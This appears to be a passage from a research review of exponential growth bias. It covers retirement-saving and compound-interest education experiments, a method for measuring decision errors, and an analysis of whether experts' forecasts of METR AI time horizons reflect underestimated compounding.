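Employees who used the full version contributed $174 a year more than those who used the control version (P = 0.021). The paper's abstract gives this as 2.3%, but it is 2.5% of the $7,078 that users contributed on average, and 0.2% of their pay. Only 48% of employees opened the tool. Among everyone invited, the difference was $61 a year and not statistically significant. The records end in April 2018, less than five months after the first invitation, so the trial can't show whether the increase lasted.

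The full version worked better for people who already knew more about finance. Its effect was $328 a year larger for each additional standard deviation on a five-question test of financial literacy. This estimate comes from the smaller group of users who had also completed a survey, and it is significant only at the 10% level after a correction for multiple tests. Still, there was no sign that the tool made up for a lack of financial knowledge, which its designers had hoped it would do.

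Goda and colleagues also expected the biggest effect among people with the most exponential growth bias, since the tool did the compounding for them. They found no such pattern. The estimated effect was larger among less biased people, but the difference was too imprecisely estimated to mean much.

Another result makes it harder to attribute the increase to a better grasp of compounding. The researchers randomly set the calculator's default return to 5% or 8%. Over 30 years, a single deposit grows 4.3-fold at 5% and 10.1-fold at 8%, so employees who kept the higher default saw much larger projections. Their contributions did not differ significantly from those of employees who started with the lower default. A higher return increases the reward for saving but shrinks the gap to the target, and these two effects may have cancelled each other out. Employees may also have responded mainly to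 seeing a gap, whatever its size.

### Explaining compound interest in rural China

Song (2020), in *Financial Illiteracy and Pension Contributions*, tested an explanation given in person. Farmers in Shaanxi province could pay 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 yuan a year into a voluntary government pension, and about 90% had chosen the minimum. In 2011, Song's team visited 1,104 households and assigned them to three groups in rotation along each village road.

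| Group | What the visitors did | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained the pension contract | 133 RMB |
| Calculation | Also went through the expected pension at each contribution level | 156 RMB |
| Education | Also asked three questions about compound interest and explained the answers | 182 RMB |

After adjustment for differences between households, education raised contributions by 53 RMB, or 40% of the control average. The calculation alone raised them by 25 RMB, or 19%. The figures come from official payment records.

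The gap between the two treatments depended on age. The visitors' calculation was for someone who starts paying at 30, and for people near that age it worked about as well as the full lesson. Among those aged 45 to 55, the lesson raised contributions by 50 RMB and the calculation by only 8. Song concludes that the lesson helped older people apply the example to their own situation. The experiment did not test a calculator tailored to each person, which might have closed much of this gap without a lesson.

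The effect also depended on what people believed beforehand. Visitors asked the education group what 100 RMB would grow to in 30 years at 9%. Of the 369 households, 201 could not answer. Among those that did, 73% chose a range below the correct 1,327 RMB and 9% chose one above it. Education raised contributions by about 70 RMB among people who chose the lowest range and by 56 among those who could not answer. People who guessed too high contributed about 22 RMB less than similar people in the control group.

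That last figure is not statistically significant (P = 0.42), and only about 14 households in the education group had guessed too high. It would otherwise be the best sign that the lesson corrected beliefs instead of pushing everyone upwards. Song also had to sort the control group by a different question, which used a 6% rate and came at the end of the visit. The difference between people who overestimated and people who could not answer is significant, but the effect did not rise steadily with the size of the underestimate.

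Compounding alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the increase, because the pension account paid only 2.5% interest. The average participant was 45. Someone that age who pays in 100 RMB a year until 60 ends up with about 1,838 RMB before subsidies. Someone who ignores compounding would expect 1,800 RMB, which is only 2% too low. Even for a person who pays in from 30 to 45 and then waits until 60, the estimate would be only 11% too low.

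Households may have underestimated interest in general, not just interest on interest. The first teaching question may also have made a strong impression, since it showed money growing 13-fold. The other two questions used the true 2.5% rate, but anyone who remembered mainly the first would expect too much from the pension.

In 2018, the education group was still paying 45 RMB a year more than the control group. Song attributes this to inertia, because only 9% of participants had changed their contribution. By contrast, the American readers of Clark and colleagues' compound-interest story showed no remaining gain in knowledge after eight months. People can keep a pension choice after forgetting the lesson behind it. A short explanation may therefore be enough when people decide once and rarely return to the question, but inertia would also preserve a choice based on a misunderstanding.

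### Why the two effects differ

The Chinese lesson had about 16 times the effect of the American calculator in percentage terms but far less in money, because the average increase of 53 RMB was worth about $8 at the time. Much of the contrast comes from the starting amounts. Most Chinese households were paying the minimum of 100 RMB and could only move in steps of 100 RMB, so any that moved up at least doubled its contribution. Most stayed at the minimum even after the lesson. About one in four households moving from 100 to 300 RMB could have produced the whole average increase. The effects are closer relative to income, at about 0.8% of the county's average rural income per person in the Chinese trial and 0.2% of pay in the American one.

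The control groups differed too. American employees in the control group received a target, a partial projection and a link for changing their contributions, any of which may have led them to save more. The $174 is only the additional effect of the calculation they didn't receive. Song's calculation group is the closer comparison, but its 19% increase is still much larger than 2.5%.

In-person contact probably explains some of the rest. Song's visitors spent about half an hour with each household during the pension's registration period and asked for a decision before they left. Federal employees received an email, and those who wanted to change their contribution had to do so later, on another website or by phone.

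A visitor can also help people who know very little. Goda and colleagues suspect that users needed some financial knowledge to understand the calculator, which asked for an account balance, a contribution and expected pension income. The employees were fairly knowledgeable, and 30% answered all five financial literacy questions correctly, compared with 10% of Americans generally. They had less to learn than the Chinese households, but the employees who knew least had nobody to explain the calculator to them.

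People in the two pension schemes had different reasons to respond. The Chinese government subsidised contributions, and a 45-year-old who paid the maximum earned about five percentage points more than on a bank deposit. Most households had taken little advantage of that return. Federal employees already had a traditional pension and Social Security, and on average they were putting thousands of dollars a year into the savings plan.

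Neither trial varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Other evidence suggests that the American result is more typical of projections delivered without a personal visit. According to Goda and colleagues, mailing income projections to University of Minnesota employees in an earlier experiment raised contributions by $85 a year, or 0.15% of pay, while retirement calculators in Chile and South Africa had negligible effects.

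### Who looks for help

Half of the federal employees invited to use a free calculator never opened it, despite up to three reminders. Those who opened it had been contributing $7,270 a year, compared with $5,382 among those who didn't, so the tool mostly reached people who were already saving more.

One explanation is that people don't know they need help. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, tested this with 96 students, who answered 32 growth questions without calculators and could earn up to $25 for accuracy. The students also stated how much they would pay for the correct answer to each question. On average, they earned $11.33 without help, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70. By this measure, 86% were overconfident, and more biased students tended to be more overconfident. That pattern is partly built into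 the measure, because someone who answers perfectly can't be overconfident.

Although the students undervalued an answer that took no skill to use, they overvalued a spreadsheet that did take skill. Those who received the spreadsheet had been willing to pay $4.59 for it, but it raised average earnings by only 14 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Cordes and colleagues found a similar confusion among 76 German business students. When the students worked without a calculator, they estimated on average a 37% chance that an answer was within 10% of the truth, but only 8% of their answers were that close. They also stated how much they would pay to use a calculator on each question. The researchers compared these offers with how much more the students earned when they later answered the same questions with a calculator.

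| Questions | Average offer | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest (such as the future value of one deposit) | €8.27 | €8.23 |
| Hardest (such as a savings plan with yearly deposits) | €8.65 | €1.62 |
| All | €8.52 | €7.04 |

The offers were almost exactly right for the easiest questions and more than five times too high for the hardest, which required a formula that most students didn't know. Even with the calculator, students got only 10% of these answers within the 10% margin, although they thought they had a 59% chance of doing so. Retirement saving raises the same kind of question, because people make regular deposits. When McKenzie and Liersch gave students a basic calculator for such questions, their median answers were almost identical to those of students who had to guess, although all the students with a calculator believed it had made them more accurate.

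The two studies seem to disagree about whether people want too little help or too much. Cordes and colleagues suggest that the order of the questions matters. Their students had to state their confidence in each answer before making an offer, which may have made them notice their doubts. If so, asking people how sure they are could increase their interest in help, though it would not show them which kind they need.

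These results favour giving people the finished projection over giving them a tool to calculate it. Levy and Tasoff recommend doing this by stating how long a loan will take to pay off or how much retirement income a contribution will produce. The federal calculator gave such a figure, but only to people who followed the link. The calculator's trial only weakly supports the idea that the most biased people avoid help. Less biased employees were slightly more likely to open the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

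### Saving more without understanding more

Laboratory experiments usually give the help to every participant and test them within the hour. In the two field trials, people could ignore the help, had other uses for their money and had to act to change anything. The trials' results suggest that a good projection can change real contributions, but that laboratory estimates of improved accuracy are a poor guide to the size of that change.

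But Song's test after the lesson shows that contributions are a poor measure of understanding. The question was what 100 RMB would grow to in 30 years at 6%.

| Group | Correct answers | Increase in contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.5% | |
| Calculation | 6.3% | 25 RMB |
| Education | 7.0% | 53 RMB |

The education group's answers were significantly more accurate than the control group's, but not significantly more accurate than the calculation group's. Yet education raised contributions about twice as much as the calculation did. Minutes after the lesson, more than nine in ten households in the education group still could not give the right answer.

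Song also fitted a model of lifetime saving to the data and estimated that education had almost eliminated the bias. On a scale where 0 is a correct perception and 1 means expecting no growth at all, the estimate was 0.67 for the control group and 0.09 for the education group. This is hard to reconcile with the test results. The estimates are based partly on people's contributions, so a household that paid in more because it trusted the visitor could appear to have understood growth better. Song argues against simple persuasion, since visitors had nothing to gain from higher contributions and were told not to push for them. The small improvement on the test supports Song's argument but leaves most of the increase in contributions unexplained.

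Higher pension contributions don't necessarily mean higher total saving, either. Song had no data on the households' other savings, so some of the money may have come from bank deposits. Moving it to a pension with a higher return could still have been sensible, but contribution records can't show whether people's new choices were better.

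## Tests of whether corrected people decide better

Two workers can fully understand compound interest and still save different amounts because one cares more about having money later instead of now. A researcher who sees only their contributions therefore can't tell a mistake from a preference. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) devised a test that separates the two and used it to compare two lessons on compound interest. The lessons looked equally beneficial by the usual measures, but only one reduced the average size of people's errors.

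### Pricing the same payment twice

In the test, a person values one future payment under two descriptions. The complex one might be the proceeds from $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day, compounded daily. The plain one is a promise of $20 in 36 days. The investment produces $20.40, so the two offers are nearly identical, but only someone who can work out compound growth will see that. The researchers don't mention that the offers match, and they mix them with others in random order.

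To measure how much a participant values an offer, the researchers show her a list of sums that they would pay within two days. For each sum, she chooses between taking it and waiting for the offer. Her valuation is the sum at which she switches, to the nearest 20 cents.

Suppose a woman would sell the plain promise for no less than $15 now, but would sell the investment for as little as $11. By her own standards, she undervalues the investment by $4. If someone offers her $13 for it, she accepts and loses $2. If she instead overvalued it at $18, she would refuse an offer of $17 and again lose $2.

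If c is her valuation of the complex offer and s her valuation of the plain one, an offer between c and s costs her the difference between that offer and s. The most she can lose is therefore:

E = |c − s|

Ambuehl and colleagues measure error mainly with E, expressed in cents per dollar of the future payment. The bias score θ compares an estimate with the correct amount, whereas E compares two choices by the same person, so researchers don't have to decide how patient she should be.

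People may have other biases that lower both valuations, such as being too impatient or doubting that the researchers will pay. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in a discussion paper with the same title, show that for small payments such biases change c and s by roughly the same factor. Someone who expects only a 50% chance of payment will halve both valuations, which also halves E. This makes the error look too small in cents, but the percentage by which a lesson reduces it stays about right, as long as the lesson doesn't affect the other biases.

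### Two lessons with similar test scores

Both lessons used a narrated slide show based on a popular investment guide. It explained compound interest, taught the rule of 72 with five worked examples, and praised compounding at length. Viewers heard Einstein's supposed description of compounding as "the most powerful force in the universe" and stories of small investments that grew into fortunes.

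In 2014, the researchers showed people the video without exercises. In 2018, they split it into three parts and added practice questions after each part, for a total of six questions. The program responded to each wrong answer. If the answer matched simple interest, the program pointed out the likely mistake and suggested how to begin the correct calculation. People had to get the last two questions right to continue. The control groups had lessons on other investment topics, which in 2018 also included practice with feedback.

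The researchers recruited 504 people for the 2014 experiment and 401 for the 2018 one, all through MTurk. After the lesson, each person valued ten payments of $12 to $20 under both descriptions and then took a five-question test on compound interest. The investments ran for 36 or 72 days, mostly at rates that made the rule of 72 easy to apply, which should have made the lessons more likely to work. Each person had a 75% chance of receiving the outcome of one randomly chosen decision, so the choices had real consequences.

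The table compares 215 people from the 2014 experiment with 348 from the 2018 one. Both counts exclude people whose choices were inconsistent. Valuations and errors are in cents per dollar of the future payment.

| Measure | Video only: control | Video only: taught | With practice: control | With practice: taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test answers | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Average value of the investment | 58.9 | 73.3 | 60.2 | 75.4 |
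| Average value of the plain promise | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 80.3 |
| Difference between the two averages | 13.3 too low | 0.6 too high | 12.3 too low | 5.0 too low |
| Average error E | 24.4 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 18.6 |

Test scores and the average value of the investment rose by almost the same amounts in both experiments. A researcher with only those two measures would conclude that practice and feedback added nothing. The video alone even looks like the better lesson, because the difference between the averages almost disappeared among people who saw only the video.

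The video alone reduced the average error by 1.6 cents, which is not statistically significant. The version with practice reduced it by 7.1 cents, or 28% (P < 0.01). Most of the error remained even with practice. Some of this remaining error may be ordinary inconsistency, since people asked the same question twice often give slightly different answers.

### How an average can improve without the people in it

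Two lessons can have the same effect on the average valuation but different effects on individual errors. In an invented example, four people each value a plain promise of $20 at $15, but they value the equivalent investment differently at first. One lesson raises everyone's valuation of the investment by $2. Another raises it by $4 for the two people whose valuations were too low and doesn't change the other two.

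| Person | Before | After the same rise for everyone | After a rise only for those too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $9 | $11 | $13 |
| Ben | $11 | $13 | $15 |
| Carla | $15 | $17 | $15 |
| Dan | $17 | $19 | $17 |
| Average valuation | $13 | $15 | $15 |
| Average error | $3 | $3 | $1 |

Both lessons bring the average valuation to $15. The uniform rise moves Anna and Ben $2 closer to the correct value and Carla and Dan $2 further from it, so the average error stays at $3. Carla was right before the lesson and is now too high, and Dan's overshoot has doubled. With the selective rise, nobody gets worse and the average error falls to $1.

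The choice of error measure can matter. Squaring the errors before averaging makes the uniform rise look like an improvement, from 14 to 10, because it gives most weight to Anna's large initial error. Squaring can be justified, since a person's expected loss is proportional to E² when all offers are equally likely. Ambuehl and colleagues report broadly similar results with both measures, so their conclusion doesn't depend on this choice.

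The real lessons resembled the two in the example. In each control group, about 60% of people undervalued the investment, and the rest valued it correctly or too highly. The video alone raised valuations across the whole range, including those already too high. Lessons with practice and feedback raised the low valuations but not the high ones.

Nobody put a value on the payments before the lesson, so the data can't show how each person's valuations changed. Some people may have moved from too low to too high while others did the reverse. Comparing the average errors of the taught and control groups is still fair, because random assignment made the groups similar before the lesson.

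### Persuasion and knowledge

In 2014, Ambuehl and colleagues showed two other groups different shortened versions of the video to find out which part changed people's choices. The first version kept the teaching but left out the exhortations and famous quotations. The second kept the persuasive material and the introductory explanation of compound interest but left out the rule of 72. The table adds these groups to the earlier results, with values and errors in cents per dollar.

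| Version | Correct test answers | Value of the investment | Value of the plain promise | Average error E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 39% | 58.9 | 72.3 | 24.4 |
| Teaching only | 65% | 63.0 | 72.3 | 22.0 |
| Persuasion only | 49% | 77.5 | 77.6 | 19.8 |
| Full video | 68% | 73.3 | 72.7 | 22.9 |

The teaching produced nearly all of the gain in test scores but had no significant effect on valuations. The persuasive version barely raised test scores, yet it raised valuations at least as much as the full video did. People learned something about compounding and changed their choices, but what they learned did not cause the change.

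Test scores are a good guide to decisions only if people use what they learned and nothing else in the lesson sways them. Neither condition held in the experiment reported in an early version of *Financial Education, Financial Competence, and Consumer Welfare* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2014). People's own accounts would not have revealed this, because many more of them said they based their decisions on calculations after seeing the full video. A later revision found that teaching without persuasion made people rely less on simple interest, but they made other mistakes instead of compounding correctly.

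The persuasive version also reduced the average error by 4.7 cents, a statistically significant change (P = 0.03). It was not clearly better than the full video, given the uncertainty in both figures. Ambuehl and colleagues regard the improvement as a lucky result of encouragement, since it doesn't seem to come from better understanding. Most people had started too low, so a general push upwards helped more than it hurt. The same push would do harm in a group that mostly started too high.

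### From one lesson to two

The original 2014 paper covered only the video and its two shortened versions, not the practice questions. It concluded that a lesson could look highly successful without improving decisions, and warned against generalising from a single short lesson.

By November 2017, the researchers had revised the paper as *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making* and related the result to workplace financial education. Employers want short courses, so these often combine a simple rule with a motivating message. The researchers suggested that people mistake the message for advice and learn too little to adjust it to their own case. They contrasted these courses with term-long school courses, which leave time for practice and discussion. The experiment with practice and feedback followed in October 2018.

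The two lessons were therefore never compared in the same randomised experiment. The 2014 participants were five years younger on average, and their median income was 30% lower. Ambuehl and colleagues analyse the experiments separately for this reason, although they report a combined analysis in which they attribute the different results to the lessons and not to the participants. The version with practice also took longer, so the extra time may have contributed to its success.

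The size of the difference is uncertain too. The average error fell by 5.5 cents more with practice than without it, but the standard errors imply a margin of error of about 6 cents. This comparison also doesn't account for a side effect of the practice version, which raised the value people placed on the plain promise by about 8 cents per dollar. A lesson on compounding shouldn't change how much people value a stated sum. The researchers suggest that such lessons can make people pay more attention to future consequences in general.

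To adjust for this, they divide each person's error by her valuation of the plain promise. The adjusted error fell from 37.5% to 25.5% with practice and rose from 34.6% to 37.2% with the video alone, though the rise was not significant. The difference between these changes gives the practice version an advantage of 14.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. This is reasonably strong evidence that practice helped, but it depends partly on the adjustment being right.

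Dao, Fenig and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Robustness to Varying Clustering Methods and Samples*, reproduced the published paper's main results from the original data. The results held when they calculated the uncertainty differently and when they included people who had been excluded for inconsistent choices. This shows that the analysis is sound, but only a new experiment could show that the effect appears again with other people.

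The researchers also didn't test anyone again after the session, so the 7.1-cent improvement might fade as the gains of Foltice's students did. The payments were small, and the interest rates were far higher than any bank's. Ambuehl and colleagues reply that larger stakes don't necessarily make people more careful. They cite a survey of university staff in which 58% had spent less than an hour deciding how much to save for retirement and how to invest their savings.

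### A rule for judging remedies

Researchers testing a remedy for exponential growth bias should calculate each person's absolute error before averaging. They should also include people whose estimates start out accurate or too high, because a remedy that raises everyone's estimates will harm them. A randomly assigned control group can replace a pretest. When the right choice depends on personal preferences, the benchmark can be what people choose when the same options are described plainly.

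Passing this test doesn't prove that people understand growth better, as the persuasive video showed. To check whether a remedy merely pushes answers up, researchers can add questions that people tend to answer too high. A remedy that teaches the skill should lower those answers.

Few earlier studies reported enough to show that correction made people more accurate rather than just raising all their answers. Cordes and colleagues, and Levy and Tasoff, came close by measuring how much students earned for accurate answers, since inflating every answer would not have earned them more. Ryan and Evers reported absolute errors for predictions from charts.

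Foltice's loan experiment gives only partial evidence that correction improves decisions, because his scores count errors in both directions but leave out many students who gave balances that were far too high. After his later tutorial on savings and inflation, the average estimate of future prices was too high, and without absolute errors we can't tell whether the tutorial made people more accurate. Schonger and Sele measure the share of answers that were too low, which also wouldn't show whether people had started to overestimate, but the spread of answers in their preprint supports the use of doubling times.

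The experiments on warnings and intermediate steps reported mainly average estimates, along with higher support for distancing. Estimates and support could both have risen among people who already expected too many cases. Banerjee and Majumdar's feedback groups gave nearly correct estimates on average, but overestimates could have raised those averages too.

In the pension trials, contributions show only whether people saved more or less. Song's larger effect among people who underestimated growth is encouraging, but too few households overestimated it to show whether the lesson harmed them. Ambuehl and colleagues also note that in an earlier version of Song's study, the effect on saving was only weakly related to how far each household's saving rate was from the best rate in his model. Future trials could use paired descriptions, with workers choosing once among contribution rates and once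 among the retirement incomes and take-home pay that those rates would produce.

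## Surveys and forecasts of AI progress: is compounding the error?

People who forecast AI progress have often guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began in 2021. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and AI experts underestimated it even more. Exponential growth bias could explain these errors, but forecasters also have to choose a growth rate and judge whether it will last, and either choice can make a forecast too low even if the arithmetic is correct.

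Growth bias doesn't explain the wider forecasting record very well. *Assessing near-term accuracy* scored experts and superforecasters on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology. People who underestimate compounding should underestimate any technology that grows by a constant percentage, although the climate questions may not all have involved that kind of growth.

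### Experiments on growth bias and AI

Meikle and Bonner (2024), in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, tested whether exponential growth bias makes people underestimate AI. According to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they ran two experiments with several hundred Americans and concluded that it does. They also found that people reject unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they chose the growth rate themselves. In the article, Meikle illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times, which he values at more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

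The article followed a doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), which found broader and more mixed results in six studies of Americans recruited through MTurk. The university quotes a question about how positive people feel when they imagine AI equal to humans in 20 years. None of the six studies used that as its measure, so the article's experiments seem to be at least partly new.

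| Study | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | Date 12 tasks that computers had done or might do | Median dates of 2020 to 2030 for four tasks already done |
| 2 | 388 | Date human-level AI or a passed Turing test | Even odds by 2040 and 2030, compared with experts' 2045 and 2040 |
| 3 | 455 | Estimate the growth of $1 in a bank | 61% too low after 20 years at 10%, 100% too low after 40 years at 50% |
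| 4 | 802 | Rate a projection from their own growth rate | Agreement of 4.29 out of 7 about humans, 4.54 about chimpanzees |
| 5 | 639 | Rate predictions for 2060 | 3.66 with bad consequences, 4.15 with good ones, 4.16 with none |
| 6 | 909 | Rate a prediction about nearly all jobs | 3.48 if computers replace people, 4.09 if they help |

Only the bank question required compounding, and it didn't mention AI. The median error for $1 after 20 years at 10% was $3.73, exactly the error someone would make by adding ten cents a year and answering $3.00 instead of $6.73. Meikle asked about AI in separate studies, so we can't tell from the results whether people who misjudged the bank account also expected less of AI.

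The question about tasks already done mostly tested whether people followed the news. In September 2017, the median participant expected a computer to beat a professional poker player in 2020, although one had already done so in 2017. People can miss that news without misjudging growth. Meikle's prediction failed when he asked about the future, because ordinary people expected human-level AI slightly sooner than experts did.

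The study that let participants choose the growth rate is more informative. Participants picked from a list how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how much computers improved each year, from 1% to 250%. The survey then projected these answers 50 years ahead and asked participants how much they agreed with the result. For someone who chose "humans are 1,000 times more intelligent" and 50% a year, the result was that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Another group answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

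Because the survey did the compounding, poor arithmetic can't explain why people disagreed with the result. Among the 318 participants who chose a growth rate of 50% or more, average agreement was 4.31 when the question was about humans and 4.89 when it was about chimpanzees. Meikle attributes the gap to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions we want to be true.

"Reject" is a strong word for these answers, since the midpoint of the scale is 4 and both groups leaned slightly towards agreement. It is also easier to believe that computers will far surpass chimpanzees, whatever people hope. Some doubt is reasonable, too. Someone who picks 50% and then sees where it leads after 50 years may decide that such growth can't last, but the list had no option for growth that slows down.

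The predictions for 2060 are better evidence that people resist bad news. Participants agreed less that computers would be able to do most human tasks when the sentence ended by mentioning mass unemployment, while an ending about freedom to pursue one's passions made no difference. But some participants may have thought unemployment was the less likely outcome.

Meikle designed the study of jobs to connect this resistance with growth bias. He expected people to resist bad news most when growth was fast, but found no significant interaction (P = 0.28). People agreed less when growth was faster, but the dates also differed. The date was 4516 with 50,000 jobs added each year, 2101 with 10% growth, and 2055 with 50% growth. Even people without growth bias might find the later dates easier to accept. The 2055 date was also wrong, because 50,000 jobs growing by 50% a year from 2018 would pass the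 question's 125 million jobs in 2038.

The dissertation therefore supports the claim about unwelcome conclusions better than the claim that growth bias makes people underestimate AI.

### Forecasts of the 80% time horizon

Errors are easier to diagnose in forecasts of a measured quantity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes their time horizons on software tasks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields. In the spring of 2026, the panel, superforecasters and members of the public all forecast METR's 80% time horizon.

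The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Respondents forecast how long it would be at the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours. In the table, the forecasts and the dates in the last column are group medians, and the other columns are calculated from the forecasts.

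| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Eight hours at that doubling time | Eight hours on a straight line | Eight hours, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

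The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is 2.27 times the starting level, or 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months. That is one doubling every 7.1 months, close to the 196 days (about 6.4 months) that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025. Someone compounding correctly at slightly less than the long-run rate would get the same forecast.

The experts' median date for an eight-hour time horizon, 2030, is much harder to explain. If the time horizon kept doubling every 7.1 months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. Even if it grew linearly, by 1.9 hours every 8.4 months, it would get there only a year later. To reach eight hours in 2030, it would have to double only once every 29 to 39 months.

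So ignoring compounding can't explain the experts' date, because linear extrapolation would have given 2028. The superforecasters' date of 2028 matches a straight line through their own forecast, but it also matches exponential growth that slows moderately, and the medians don't distinguish between the two. The public's date is about eight years later than a straight line through its forecast would give.

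Medians from separate questions may not match any one expert's view. Suppose one expert expects 5 hours by the end of 2026, then a stall, with eight hours reached in 2032. Another expects 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, and a third expects 2 hours and 2030. The medians are 3.4 hours and 2030, a pair that nobody gave. But this can't fully explain the mismatch. If every expert had assumed steady exponential growth from 1.5 hours, those who expected faster growth would have given both higher forecasts and earlier dates, so the same expert would have been in the middle on both questions and the medians would have matched. Some experts must have expected growth to slow or answered the two questions inconsistently.

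### Newer measurements

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the best measured figure had covered 84% of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year, and it had passed the public's median forecast.

Much of this surprise came from the starting point. If the time horizon had doubled every 7.1 months from the new figure, it would have reached about 6.6 hours by the end of 2026, nearly twice the experts' forecast. A forecast that compounds perfectly from an old measurement will still be too low. But one unusually strong model can put the latest figure above the trend, so the jump doesn't prove that the long-run growth rate changed.

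In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. These are 50% time horizons, so they don't directly test forecasts of 80% time horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. At that ratio, 27 hours at 50% would mean about 4.9 hours at 80%, more than any group's median forecast. This conversion is rough, since the ratio may be different for newer models and harder tasks.

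### The wrong rate, in both directions

For the end-of-2026 forecast, choosing the growth rate mattered more than compounding it correctly. Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's long-run doubling time gives 3.7 hours with correct compounding and 2.9 hours if the monthly gain stays constant. The public's forecast of 3 hours is close to the linear answer, but the linear and compounded answers differ by less than an hour. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, which gives 5.6 hours.

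This happened even to a METR researcher who knows how to extrapolate. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, the researcher calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up. A month later, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the researcher called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

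By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours. On that evidence, the January forecast was close and the February revision was far too high, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. The researcher had reacted to the new estimate for Opus 4.6 despite noting that its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Other people who follow these trends have also guessed too high. ryan_greenblatt had thought a 50% time horizon of eight hours was plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. A reader of tdo's post pointed out that *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, included a curve that reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, assuming that the doubling time would shrink. Even Claude Mythos Preview fell short of four hours the following May. These errors don't look like exponential growth bias, which would have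 made the forecasters guess too low.

### Expecting a slowdown, or doubting the measure

The experts may have expected progress to slow, and *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* gives a reason to expect that. It argues that progress sped up as AI companies put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of that power. But even the earlier pace it reports, about threefold a year, doubles the time horizon every 7.6 months. At that pace, a time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in October 2027. To arrive at 2030, the experts would have had to expect progress to come much closer to stalling.

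Many people distrust METR's measure, and their distrust is partly justified. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs are messier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations in the November tests, but METR staff found none of them useful. Lewis (2026) objects more fundamentally in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so whether progress counts as exponential depends on what one measures.

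These are good reasons to doubt that a doubled time horizon means doubled usefulness, but weaker reasons for a late date in this survey, because a sceptic can still predict the next number on a chart. The trend is also less sensitive to measurement error than the individual time horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

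By the METR researcher's count, only 19 of METR's tasks at the time would take a person more than eight hours. This matters for the date because a forecaster could reasonably have thought that models would reach the threshold some time before METR could measure it.

### Unwelcome conclusions and question wording

The survey results also appear to fit motivated reasoning. About 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The more optimistic the group, the earlier its median date for AI reaching eight hours. But the groups also differ in what they know about AI and how much they practise forecasting, and three groups are too few to separate these influences.

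The wording of the date question may explain part of the gap. By the institute's description, experts predicted when a model will achieve 80% success on tasks that take an expert "8 hours or more". Taken literally, this is harder than reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours, because it includes 20- or 50-hour tasks, on which the same model would succeed less often. An expert who read the question this way could give a late date without expecting progress to slow.

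Schonger and Sele's Swiss students underestimated growth less often when asked for a time, but the experts were more cautious about AI when they gave a date. The students had read that the epidemic would grow at a constant rate, while the experts had to decide for themselves whether AI progress would. A distant threshold also leaves more time for something to go wrong.

Other surveys suggest that wording can have very large effects on forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critique of the panel, cites a survey in which asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed the median date for human-level AI by 69 years. One of the panel's researchers replied that the two words don't necessarily mean the same thing, but agreed that framing matters.

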